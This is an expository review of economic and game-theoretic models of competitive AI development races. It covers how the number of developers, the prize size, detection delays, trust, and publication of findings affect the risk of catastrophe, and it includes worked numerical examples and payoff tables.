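In the example, the critical number is three. With five developers, AGI arrives safely 73 percent of the time, and each developer then has a one-in-five chance of winning the prize. Each also has a 27 percent chance of losing 1 in a disaster, so AGI is worth about −0.13 to each on average. But a developer that stays out gives up its chance at the prize and remains exposed to a disaster caused by the other four. After discounting, racing is worth −0.09, compared with −0.19 for staying out. Staying out delays AGI somewhat, but too little to make up for the lost prize.

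All five developers would do better if none of them raced, since each would then get 0. But that would not be an equilibrium, because a developer that entered alone could go slowly, accept a risk of about 21 percent, and expect to gain 0.17. Its expected payoff would become negative only once the others had entered too.

Dziuda gives the same reason for racing in UChicago Harris's account of the paper (2026). She says a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it was in the market. Harris is the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. The authors think this reason helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in development, and why companies may sincerely want rules that bind the whole industry. This explanation is plausible, but executives might also act this way because they think they are more careful than their rivals, or because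 they expect regulation to hurt their rivals more.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that a company can make now or later. In its "suicide region", competition pushes companies to invest and deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. According to the paper, racing is then the only rational strategy, even if the disaster would be existential. This conclusion holds only if rivals will race whatever the developer does. If they would stop when the developer stops, the developer should compare racing with nobody racing, which is better in the example.

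### When extra resources make developers safer

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every developer more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of developers is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few developers.

The example suggests why both changes happen at the same number of developers. When there are two developers, they expect to gain from AGI, so they want it sooner, which is one reason to spend on speed. More resources shorten the wait however developers divide them between speed and safety, which weakens that reason and leaves more for safety. When there are five developers, they expect to lose from AGI, so they want it later, which holds back their spending on speed. With more resources, AGI will come soon anyway,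 so going slowly delays it less and developers have less reason to do it. If every developer has ten times the resources, the risk falls slightly with two developers, from 22 to 20 percent, and rises slightly with five, from 27 to 28 percent.

A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capability. It is hard to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number, because that number depends on how bad a disaster is relative to how good winning is, and nobody has measured that ratio for actual developers. In the example, the critical number is four if a disaster is half as bad as winning is good, and below three if a disaster is even slightly worse than winning is good.

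The effect of adding a developer also depends on what kind of developer it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a publicly funded developer that puts safety first can improve welfare in some circumstances, even though it adds a competitor. It would offer a safer route to AGI and could lead private developers to be more careful too.

### What a month of delay must achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much safer a month of delay must make the world for a developer to accept the delay. The race starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

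Slower development has two opposing effects on the danger. Developers know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more months at each level with a dangerous system in use. The first effect is larger in Gan's main scenario. Let *V* be the amount by which total hazard would fall if every developer took a month longer. Hazard adds up over time, and a total of *H* means a probability of disaster of 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. If *V* is 0.05, a month's delay by everyone would raise the chance of survival by about 5 percent of its current value.

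If there is no disaster, each developer ends the race with a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. The contest function multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e<sup>κ</sup> for each month the developer arrives before that rival, so being early matters more when κ is larger.

If *N* developers are level, one that chose to arrive a month later would lose in two ways and gain in one. Each effect can be written as a fraction of that developer's expected payoff.

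- It receives its payoff a month later, which costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate.
- Its chance of winning, currently 1/*N*, falls by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by the expected payoff, *B* + Π/*N*, gives a cost of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, or Π/(Π + *NB*).
- Its own systems account for only one *N*th of the hazard, so its delay reduces the total by *V*/*N*.

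The developer accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying everything by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

A rule that delayed all developers together would reduce the hazard by the full *V* and leave the contest unchanged, so they would jointly accept it whenever *V* is at least *r*. A developer deciding alone has a higher threshold for *V*, for two reasons. Its delay protects all *N* developers, but the developer counts only its own benefit, which adds (*N* − 1)*r* to the threshold. The developer also loses ground in the contest, which adds κ(*N* − 1)π.

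The table applies the formula with Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ of 0.075, and prize worth three times *B*. With these values, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The first four rows are in percent a month.

| | Two developers | Three developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uncounted shared hazard | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
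| Contest for the prize | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Reduction needed to accept a month's delay | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 11% | 50% | 95% |
| Length of the race | 27.7 months | 18 months | 14.6 months |
| Probability of disaster in the scenario | 53% | 75% | 81% |

Adding a developer raises the contest term because each developer has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize also becomes a smaller share of the industry's total value, but not by enough to offset the increase. With four developers, research reaches the model's maximum, since 5 percent always goes to safety.

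### Where the disaster probabilities come from

The probabilities of 53, 75 and 81 percent describe a scenario and are not estimates of the danger. The 75 percent figure is an input that Gan takes, along with the 18-month race and the three developers, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that the three developers spend half their computing power on capability research and chooses κ to make that an equilibrium. Gan calculates the other two figures by applying the same κ to two and four developers.

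This method is also much of the reason the contest term is so large. With three developers, discounting and uncounted hazard total only 0.75 percent a month, while the assumed speed requires 8.3 percent, so the contest term has to make up the difference. Gan acknowledges that this split follows largely from the target. If being early is less decisive than the fitted κ implies, the race is slower. Halving κ lowers the risk with three developers to 49 percent, a slightly larger reduction than removing one developer gives.

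The contest and the uncounted hazard also increase each other's effect on the risk. Without the contest, the three developers would spend only 0.33 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would be 12 percent. If the contest remained but each developer counted all the hazard from its own research, the risk would be 33 percent. A common rule that deals with both lowers the risk to 6 percent, but the race then takes 69 months, which is a long time to hold an agreement together. If the rule is allowed to delay the finish by at most a year, the risk is 47 percent, not far below the 53 percent for a race between two developers with no rule.

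The incentive to race is much weaker when the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75. For three developers, a month's delay then has to reduce hazard by only 1.7 percent to be worthwhile, and a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent. Gan attributes 44 percent of the gap between racing and the rule to the contest, compared with 65 percent in the main scenario. These shares are averages over the two orders in which one can remove the contest and the uncounted hazard.

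### What the modeller holds fixed

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's resources fixed, so a newcomer leaves less for everyone else. In Gan's model, a newcomer brings its own computing power and takes nothing from the others. The first assumption fits when chips and skilled researchers are scarce, and the second fits when a new developer can raise money and build its own data centres.

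In the earlier example, the choice between these assumptions barely changes how dangerous AGI is, but it greatly changes when AGI arrives. If five developers share the resources that two had, they spend 27 percent on speed and take a little over seven years on average. If each of the five has as much as one of the original two, they spend 28 percent on speed and take about three years.

Gan's main model also holds the total hazard fixed for any given speed. When a fourth developer joins three others, each one's share of the danger falls from a third to a quarter, so the newcomer makes the other three's systems less dangerous. This assumption isolates the effect of competition, but it is hard to believe that a new company building frontier systems would have that effect. Gan therefore also examines a version in which each developer's systems are equally dangerous however many others there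 are.

In that version, each developer may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises. A developer accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 7.5 percent when there are two developers, 8.3 percent with three, 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. Beyond three, one developer's extra month of speed is less likely to decide who wins, but it adds as much danger as before. Each developer therefore goes at the same speed in a field of five as in a field of two, but the five together create two and a half times the hazard. Interpolating between Gan's reported figures puts the probability of disaster at about 55 percent with two developers and 87 percent with five. Gan finds that total risk rises with each addition from one developer to five, but does not prove that it always does.

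This version also helps to explain Polborn's opposite result. In Polborn's model too, a developer gains less from going faster when the field is large, but the danger to it is the same. Polborn contrasts this with ordinary pollution, where each polluter suffers a smaller share of the harm as the population grows. A disaster that kills everyone is just as bad for each developer however many others there are. The models differ in how they combine the developers' risks. Polborn counts only the least restrained developer, so the total risk falls if each developer becomes more careful. Gan adds the developers' hazards together, so the total can still rise if there are enough developers, even when each is more careful.

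| What stays the same as developers join | What each developer does | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| The industry's resources (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Moves resources from safety to speed | Rises |
| Resources per developer, and total hazard at a given speed (Gan) | Speeds up until it reaches the maximum | Rises |
| Resources per developer, and hazard per developer (Gan) | Speeds up from two to three developers, then slows | Rises in the cases calculated |
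| The hazard set by the least restrained developer (Polborn, if the prize is worth no more than a disaster costs) | Keeps the same restrictions or tightens them | Stays the same or falls |

The right way of counting depends on the kind of disaster. If the danger is that a system escapes its developer's control through a mistake peculiar to that developer, every new developer adds another chance of disaster, so it is natural to hold the hazard per developer fixed. If a certain level of capability is dangerous whoever reaches it, only the most advanced system matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also make this assumption in *Racing to Ruin*, and they note that their argument for an upper limit on how far two developers push the technology extends to more than two. Real developers probably fall between these cases, because they use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so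 their systems may well fail for the same reasons.

A second developer can also slow the first one down if their technology is similar. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) let two developers choose between deploying now and testing for another period. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and a developer can withdraw an unsafe one. The first to deploy gains a larger share of the market, which can lead both to deploy too early. But if their systems are alike, each can wait and learn from the other's experience. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome moves from deployment that is too early, to too little early deployment to maximise the developers' joint profit, and finally to no early deployment. Competition can therefore make developers more hesitant, but this result applies only to disasters that people survive and can learn from.

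### What one developer's restraint achieves

If one developer slows down, much of the benefit depends on how its rivals react. According to UChicago Harris, a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that when one developer credibly commits to more safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize and the number of developers.

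One developer's restraint is less likely to spread to its rivals when there are more developers. When a developer slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason to slow down too. But with three or more developers, an extra month of speed also raises each rival's chance of winning by more than it did before, which is a reason to hurry. If the developer slows down slightly, the first reason is stronger only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*. This is always true with two developers, but the prize must be worth more than three times *B* with three developers and more than eight times *B* with four.

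Gan's main scenario is exactly on the boundary for three developers, so rivals react to a large change by one developer but not to a small one. If one developer slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of disaster falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of that reduction comes from the slower developer's own systems. By interpolation from Gan's figures, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not reacted. In Polborn's model, the risk would not fall unless the rivals reacted, because they would still determine the level of danger.

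In Gan's model, a joint promise to go slowly would not hold by itself, because each developer would gain by speeding up once the others had slowed. Gan objects to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 because auditing safety work does not remove the incentive to race.

### Publishing every finding

The incentive to race disappears in Gan's model if every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. All developers then reach each level of capability at the same time, so none can get ahead and the contest term is zero. The uncounted hazard disappears as well. Each developer's research supplies one *N*th of the shared progress, so it brings everyone's arrival forward and raises the common hazard in the same proportion. Each developer therefore accepts delay whenever *V* is at least *r*, as it would under a common rule, and the risk in the main scenario falls to 6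 percent. This condition does not depend on the number of developers, so the pace would be the same with two developers or ten.

Gan calls this arrangement open source, but it requires much more than releasing a finished AI model. A developer that publishes its research three months late has a three-month lead, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to do more of that research. Gan's game-theoretic model also leaves out foreign competitors, who can read the published findings. If they publish nothing, they can combine those findings with their own and get ahead. The result therefore depends on every serious competitor taking part and on some way to detect private research.

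## Races in which developers watch and answer one another

In Gan's model, a joint promise to go slowly fails because each developer picks one pace for the whole race, so the others cannot respond if one of them speeds up. Real developers watch one another and change their plans, and when a model allows this, Nash equilibrium does not always predict a race. Fudenberg and Koh analyse two such models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), developers can speed up, slow down and start again at any time. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), each developer goes at full speed until it stops for good.

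### When restraint is an equilibrium

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two developers each choose a speed of up to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. The safety threshold is the level of capability that this research can support. Both developers face a hazard only while the leader is above the threshold, and the hazard may rise as the leader gets further above it. Pausing does not remove the hazard immediately, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety research catches up.

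Developer *i*'s payoff is

∫ e<sup>−*rt*</sup> × *S*(*t*) × exp(α*A<sub>i</sub>* − β*A<sub>j</sub>*) d*t*,

taken over all future time. Here *r* is the discount rate, *S*(*t*) is the chance that no disaster has happened by time *t*, and the last factor is the developer's rate of profit at that time, which depends on its own capability *A<sub>i</sub>* and its rival's, *A<sub>j</sub>*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a developer always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, developers that are level with each other go at full speed until they reach the safety threshold, then advance only as fast as safety research does. If they are level but somewhat above the threshold, both pause. A developer that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, and one that is ahead eventually waits for the other, provided that safety research is not too far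 behind.

This example uses invented numbers to compare the strategies. Let α be 0.4 and β be 0.2, so that a developer's own full-speed progress raises its profit by 40 percent a year, and its rival's full-speed progress lowers that growth rate by 20 percentage points. Safety research moves at half speed, the discount rate is 30 percent a year, and the hazard is a constant 15 percent a year whenever the leader is above the threshold. The developers start level and exactly on the threshold. If each had to choose one speed forever, a developer's payoff, in years of its starting profit, would be as follows.

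| | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Pace forever | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Race forever | 6.7 | 4.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a one-shot model predicts that both race. But if each developer sees the other's speed and can respond at once, a developer that breaks away has a rival racing right behind it and gets 4.0 instead of 6.7. That is less than the 5.0 it gets by keeping to the pace of safety research, so it has no reason to break away. The rival doesn't need to make a threat or remember who broke away, because under the pacing strategy any developer that is behind races to catch up.

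Whether pacing works depends on the hazard. A developer that races for a year instead of pacing permanently raises its profit by about (1 − *g*)α, or 20 percent, if its rival does not match it. If the rival does, the gain is only (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 10 percent. Racing also brings a year's exposure to the hazard. With a constant hazard λ, this trade-off produces three regions.

| Hazard | In the example | Which of the two strategies is an equilibrium |
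|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 10% a year | Racing only |
| λ between the two cutoffs | 10% to 20% a year | Both |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Above 20% a year | Pacing only |

In the lowest region, both developers would rather race together than pace together, so they have no reason to coordinate. In the middle region, a developer gains from racing only if its rival does not respond, so pacing can be an equilibrium. Racing is also an equilibrium there. If the rival will race regardless, a developer level with it cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival still sets the frontier. A developer with a lead could make things safer for a while by slowing down, but it would lose more in profit than the added safety is worth. In the highest region, a leader on the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing, so racing from every position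 is no longer an equilibrium.

When the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh apply the same cutoffs to the constant hazard that would give endless racing the same value. They also ask whether developers could sustain pacing more often by remembering past conduct and threatening to race forever after any breach. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, such threats can sustain permanent pacing only where pacing is worth at least as much as racing, which the simpler strategy already required.

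### Why the progress of safety research matters so much

In the example, a hazard of 15 percent a year is in the middle region because safety research moves at half of full speed. At 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 4 and 8 percent, and pacing would be the only equilibrium of the two. At 20 percent, they would rise to 16 and 32 percent, and only racing would be an equilibrium. Developers give up less by waiting for safety research when it moves faster, so its speed affects their willingness to slow down as well as the danger itself.

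This effect has a limit. If the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves at almost full speed. Racing then opens the gap so slowly that developers face little danger for a long time.

The outcome also depends on where the developers start. Suppose the developers in the example are level but already above the threshold. If they pause, they give up growth and remain exposed to the hazard until safety research catches up. Pausing is worth more than racing only if that takes less than about a year. If it takes longer, both developers race even under the pacing strategy, so an agreement to slow down could come too late to be self-enforcing.

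Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research as given. But developers fund much of this research and can choose to do less of it. They may also need more capable models to study, in which case a pause would slow safety research. Either effect could move developers from one region to another.

### Hidden capabilities

Developers usually test and use their systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that a developer's capability becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed deployment lag. If both developers have been pacing and one secretly goes to full speed, its rival finds out only when the first model developed at that speed is deployed. By then the developer that sped up has a lead that its rival can never close, since neither can exceed full speed.

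With the example's 15 percent hazard, racing in secret becomes worthwhile if the lag is longer than about three years. At 11 percent, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is about six months. If growth, discounting and the hazard were all five times as high as in the 15 percent example, the limit would fall to about seven and a half months. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, developers can sustain pacing with any lag, because racing would not be worthwhile even if the rival never found out.

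In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each developer gains from being watched if its rival is watched too, so developers have a reason to let outsiders see their unreleased systems. They suggest that embedded evaluators could follow a developer's internal progress. These could be staff from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Observation makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium whatever the observation lag. Developers could watch each other closely and still race because each expects the other to.

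### Why perfect observation caps the frontier

*Racing to Ruin* instead assumes that the hazard depends on how advanced the leading technology is and exists only while a developer is pushing that technology further. In effect, disaster strikes when the technology reaches some unknown level. If both developers stop, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

If two developers are equally advanced and one stops, the other can raise its profit by some percentage by going a little further, but it risks losing everything. At first the gain exceeds the risk. As the technology advances, it reaches a level, here called the cap, where the gain no longer exceeds the risk even though the rival has stopped.

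Fudenberg and Koh prove that no subgame-perfect equilibrium takes the technology past the cap if each developer sees immediately when the other stops. A developer with no active rival would stop at the cap, so if one developer stops there, the other will see this and stop too. Each prefers that outcome to continuing, and needs to trust only that the other will act in its own interest. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would similarly favour slowing down if everyone else did.

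The cap can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each developer earns a share of a prize that grows with its own capability, and the share depends on how far ahead it is. When the developers are level, going further alone raises profit at a rate of 80 percent a year, with 30 points coming from the larger prize and 50 from the larger share. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year, compounded continuously, so it reaches 80 percent after about three and a half years. In the equilibrium they calculate for this case, both developers go to the cap, by which time the chance of disaster, worked out from their formulas, is 78 percent. If shares did not depend on who was ahead, both would stop after about a year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster.

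An agreement to stop together before the cap would not hold, because each developer would gain by continuing once the other had stopped, and the one that had stopped could not start again to punish it. Fudenberg and Koh note that if stopping were reversible, the threat of resuming could support earlier restraint. But the same threats could also support racing past the cap, because the proof that racing ends there relies on stopping being permanent.

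The result also changes if existing technology stays dangerous after everyone stops. Stopping then avoids only the additional risk from going further, so a severe but constant hazard gives developers no reason to stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology makes them go further, because they have less of a future to protect. Existing systems also stay dangerous in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but there a higher hazard favours restraint, probably because safety research eventually makes a paused system safe, so waiting is worthwhile.

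### How slow detection can make racing self-enforcing

Now suppose that a developer learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. A developer that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever is each developer's best reply to a rival that races until it learns of a stop. Both then race until disaster, which is certain to happen eventually.

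Fudenberg and Koh's main example has a hazard of 1. If time is measured in years, this means about a 63 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing. Measured in years of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 to each developer, while each gets 10 if both stop at once. If one stops and its rival never finds out, the one that stopped gets only 0.74. Although both would do much better by stopping together, endless racing is an equilibrium when the average delay is longer than 15 years.

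That is far longer than most developers would need to notice that a competitor had stopped releasing better models, so in this example slow detection alone is not a convincing reason to expect endless racing. The limit depends on the parameters, though, and is ten months with a discount rate of 50 percent, a hazard of 0.65, α of 0.6 and β of 0.2. A smaller problem remains even when the delay is below the limit. Each developer would rather stop second, so both may continue past the cap for a while in the hope that the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

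### Trusting a rival to stop

So far, each developer has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each developer is unsure whether its rival is rational or a "crazy" type that never stops. A rational developer that did not believe in the danger would behave the same way as the crazy type. Trust is the probability that the rival is the type that would stop under the right conditions.

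The developers can now show restraint in two ways. Both can stop at an agreed time, each relying on the other to do so, or one can stop first and hope the other follows once it finds out. Stopping first requires more trust when detection is slow. In the main example, where the average detection delay is two years, the possible levels of trust divide into three zones.

- Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is an endless race. A developer would be too likely to stop alone.
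- Between about 9 and 17 percent, there is an equilibrium in which rational developers stop together immediately, and another in which they race forever. Neither would stop first if it expected the other to race.
- Above about 17 percent, endless racing is no longer certain in any equilibrium. The chance that two rational developers race forever is at most the square of the ratio between the odds at the boundary and the actual odds that a rival is rational. At 50 percent trust, this limit is about 4 percent.

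As detection gets faster, outcomes can worsen before they improve. The payoffs in the table follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, with trust at 8.3 percent.

| | Four-year average delay | One-year average delay | Six-month average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the agreed time | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stop first while the rival waits for proof | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
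| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

When proof that a rival has stopped takes four years to arrive, a developer does better by stopping at the agreed time than by waiting for the proof. With a one-year delay, waiting is better, so each developer waits for the other and the agreement collapses. Stopping first would break the deadlock, but it is still worth less than racing, so every equilibrium is an endless race. With a six-month delay, a rational rival would follow soon enough to make stopping first better than racing. Endless racing is then no longer an equilibrium, although the agreement to stop together still fails.

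This does not mean regulators should avoid improving detection, because the harmful effect occurs only at certain levels of trust, and in the example endless racing is an equilibrium even with the four-year delay. A modest improvement could still be worse than none if developers have already agreed on a date to stop and are relying on each other to keep to it.

The percentages are low because disaster in the example is very likely and developers care a great deal about the future, so they are not estimates of how much trust real developers need. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1 and the discount rate is 30 percent instead of 10, the trust needed to rule out endless racing rises from 5 to 27 percent, even with instant detection.

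### Does knowing a rival's capability make the race riskier?

Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's results, but the two models concern different information. In Armstrong's model, each developer chooses only once, after learning its position. If a rival is close behind, the leader cuts safety to stay ahead, and neither can respond to the other's choice. In the basic version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, developers always know their positions, and transparency matters because it determines how soon a developer can respond when its rival speeds up.

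However, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept Armstrong's assumption that each developer chooses only once and still found that public knowledge of capabilities often lowers the risk. Since developers in their model can't respond to one another, the benefit must come from knowing their own position in the race.

Their model has two states, and the payoffs are Armstrong's. The main difference is that the stronger competitor does not always win. If competitor *i* has capability *x<sub>i</sub>* and safety level *s<sub>i</sub>*, its performance is *k<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*, and its chance of winning is

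e<sup>*mk<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / (e<sup>*mk<sub>i</sub>*</sup> + e<sup>*mk<sub>j</sub>*</sup>).

The parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much performance affects who wins. At *m* = 0 the winner is random, and when *m* is very large the better performer almost certainly wins, as in Armstrong's model.

The effect of luck is clear when two competitors are equally capable and know it. A competitor that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but its victory would be more dangerous. These effects balance when both choose a safety level of 2/(*m*η), where η is enmity. If that value is above 1, both choose complete safety. With enmity at 0.9, they take no risk when *m* is 2. The chance of disaster is 26 percent when *m* is 3, 63 percent when it is 6, and close to 100 percent when it is very large. In Armstrong's model, such competitors always cause a disaster.

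Public information therefore lets competitors be careful when it shows they are far apart, but may lead them to cut safety when it shows they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger from close races outweighs the benefit only when decisiveness is high. In their illustration, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. At that level, a competitor with a performance lead of 0.5, half of what dropping every precaution would add, wins about 95 percent of the time.

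That figure is for one set of values, with capabilities of up to 1.44 and enmity of 0.9. At those values, Armstrong's own formulas give nearly the same risk, about 49.5 percent, under either kind of information. When capabilities vary more widely, his formulas make public information clearly worse, so the example does not establish how decisive a race must be in general. It does show that the harm from public information depends on more than developers' inability to respond.

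It is hard to judge whether AI development is decisive enough for this to matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when nobody knows which approach will work. In their example, the atomic bomb, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much more certain that a bomb was feasible, and the American programme became faster and more secretive. If progress in AI comes mainly from scaling up known methods, AI development is more like the bomb programme in 1942 than bomb research in 1939 and 1940.

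The other historical cases are weaker evidence. The paper uses four cases, one for each combination of public or private information with a small or large gap. The missile race of the 1950s, for instance, illustrates the danger of private information when the gap is large. The United States thought it was far behind and built quickly, but by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The model does not allow for such a false belief, because its competitors know their own capability and the range of possible rivals. A single case for each combination also cannot separate the effect of information from other differences between the cases.

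Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the chance of disaster. Competitors then become less careful, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own choice. If neither competitor knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9, and the winner's and loser's safety count equally, safety falls to 55 percent of its level when only the winner's counts, unless the cap at complete safety applies. In their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues caution readers against changing their views too much because of any one model, including their own.

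A policy might place an evaluator inside each company to report when the company exceeded an agreed pace, without publishing how capable its systems were. Rivals could then respond, but would not learn that they were close enough to overtake the leader by cutting safety. This would work only if rivals trusted the evaluator, and they would probably still learn a good deal about each other's capabilities from released products.

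### What the leader can offer a laggard

The gap between competitors also matters when the race unfolds over time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this line of work a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low. A laggard that badly wants to stop the leader from winning may accept dangers that a less hostile one would not.

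The leader can also offer the laggard something in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, although when the rewards of being first are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two developers is of a suitable size. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader offers the laggard a chance to catch up, giving up its advantage so that the laggard will then keep to the pace of safety research. A developer that expects to stay far ahead may not think this exchange is worthwhile.

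### From two developers to many

Most of these results are for exactly two developers. The exception is the cap under perfect observation, which Fudenberg and Koh argue in a footnote applies to any number. If all the developers but one have stopped at the cap, the last will stop too. The second-to-last knows this and stops, and the same reasoning works backwards to the first. Fudenberg and Koh do not extend their results on delayed detection or trust in the same way.

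Adding developers probably does the most harm by weakening trust. One developer that never stops is enough to keep the hazard going, and, as in the stag hunt with many developers, expecting restraint from every rival becomes harder as the field grows. In a field of five, each developer must also detect what four companies are doing instead of one, and it must wait for the slowest detection before it can be sure.

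A larger field could also make pacing more attractive. Suppose a third developer joins the example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and each rival's progress reduces a developer's profit growth by the same 20 points. If all three raced, nobody's profit would grow, so pacing together would beat racing together however small the hazard. But a developer that raced alone in secret would gain as much as before, so the three would need to detect a breach quickly for pacing to last.

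## Developers as a population that imitates success

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, developers work out how a rival would respond to each of their moves. In evolutionary models, developers simply copy strategies that earn more, and the modeller studies which strategies spread. Modellers have mostly applied this approach to AI developers and regulators, though *Trust or Check?* (2026) applies it to users and the companies that serve them.

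### How copying works

Most of these models have a fixed number of developers, *Z*. At each step, one developer with payoff *f<sub>A</sub>* compares itself with another, picked at random, whose payoff is *f<sub>B</sub>*. It copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(*f<sub>B</sub>* − *f<sub>A</sub>*)</sup>).

The parameter β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 the developer has a 50 percent chance of copying its rival, whatever the two earn. When β is very large, it almost always copies a more successful rival and almost never copies a less successful one. If the rival earns 10 more, the chance of copying it is 52 percent at β = 0.01 and 73 percent at β = 0.1.

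Copying alone eventually leaves every developer with the same strategy, so modellers add mutation, a small chance that a developer switches to a random strategy. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) explains the usual shortcut, which is to assume that mutations are so rare that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population then jumps between states in which everyone uses the same strategy. The modeller calculates the chance of each jump and uses these chances to predict the share of time that the population spends in each state over the long run.

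### Nash's own population reading

John Nash described a similar process in his 1950 doctoral thesis. In what he called the "mass-action" interpretation of equilibrium, large populations play a game repeatedly. The participants need not understand the whole game or reason carefully about it. They only learn from experience which strategies work better. If average behaviour settles down, the frequencies of the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes that classical game theory usually doesn't specify the process that produces an equilibrium.

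For a very large population without mutation, the standard description of the process is the replicator equation. If a share *x* of developers are safe, that share changes at the rate

*x*(1 − *x*)(*f*<sub>safe</sub> − *f*<sub>unsafe</sub>).

A rest point is a share at which change stops. Every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to a rest point, but some rest points are not equilibria. For example, a population of safe developers stays safe even in a prisoner's dilemma because there is nobody unsafe to copy, but one unsafe newcomer would upset it. If a population stays close to a rest point after any small disturbance, that point must be a Nash equilibrium. A population also returns after a small disturbance to any strict equilibrium, in which any other choice would leave a player worse off. With three or more strategies, however, it may keep cycling and never settle.

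### A race for a distant prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies these methods to an AI race in which two developers must each complete *W* steps of development. In each round, a developer either pays a cost *c* to act safely and advances one step, or acts unsafely at no cost and advances *s* > 1 steps. The two share a market income of *b* per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie. A developer that always acts unsafely has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its own payoff, and this probability is proportionally lower if it acts unsafely only some of the time.

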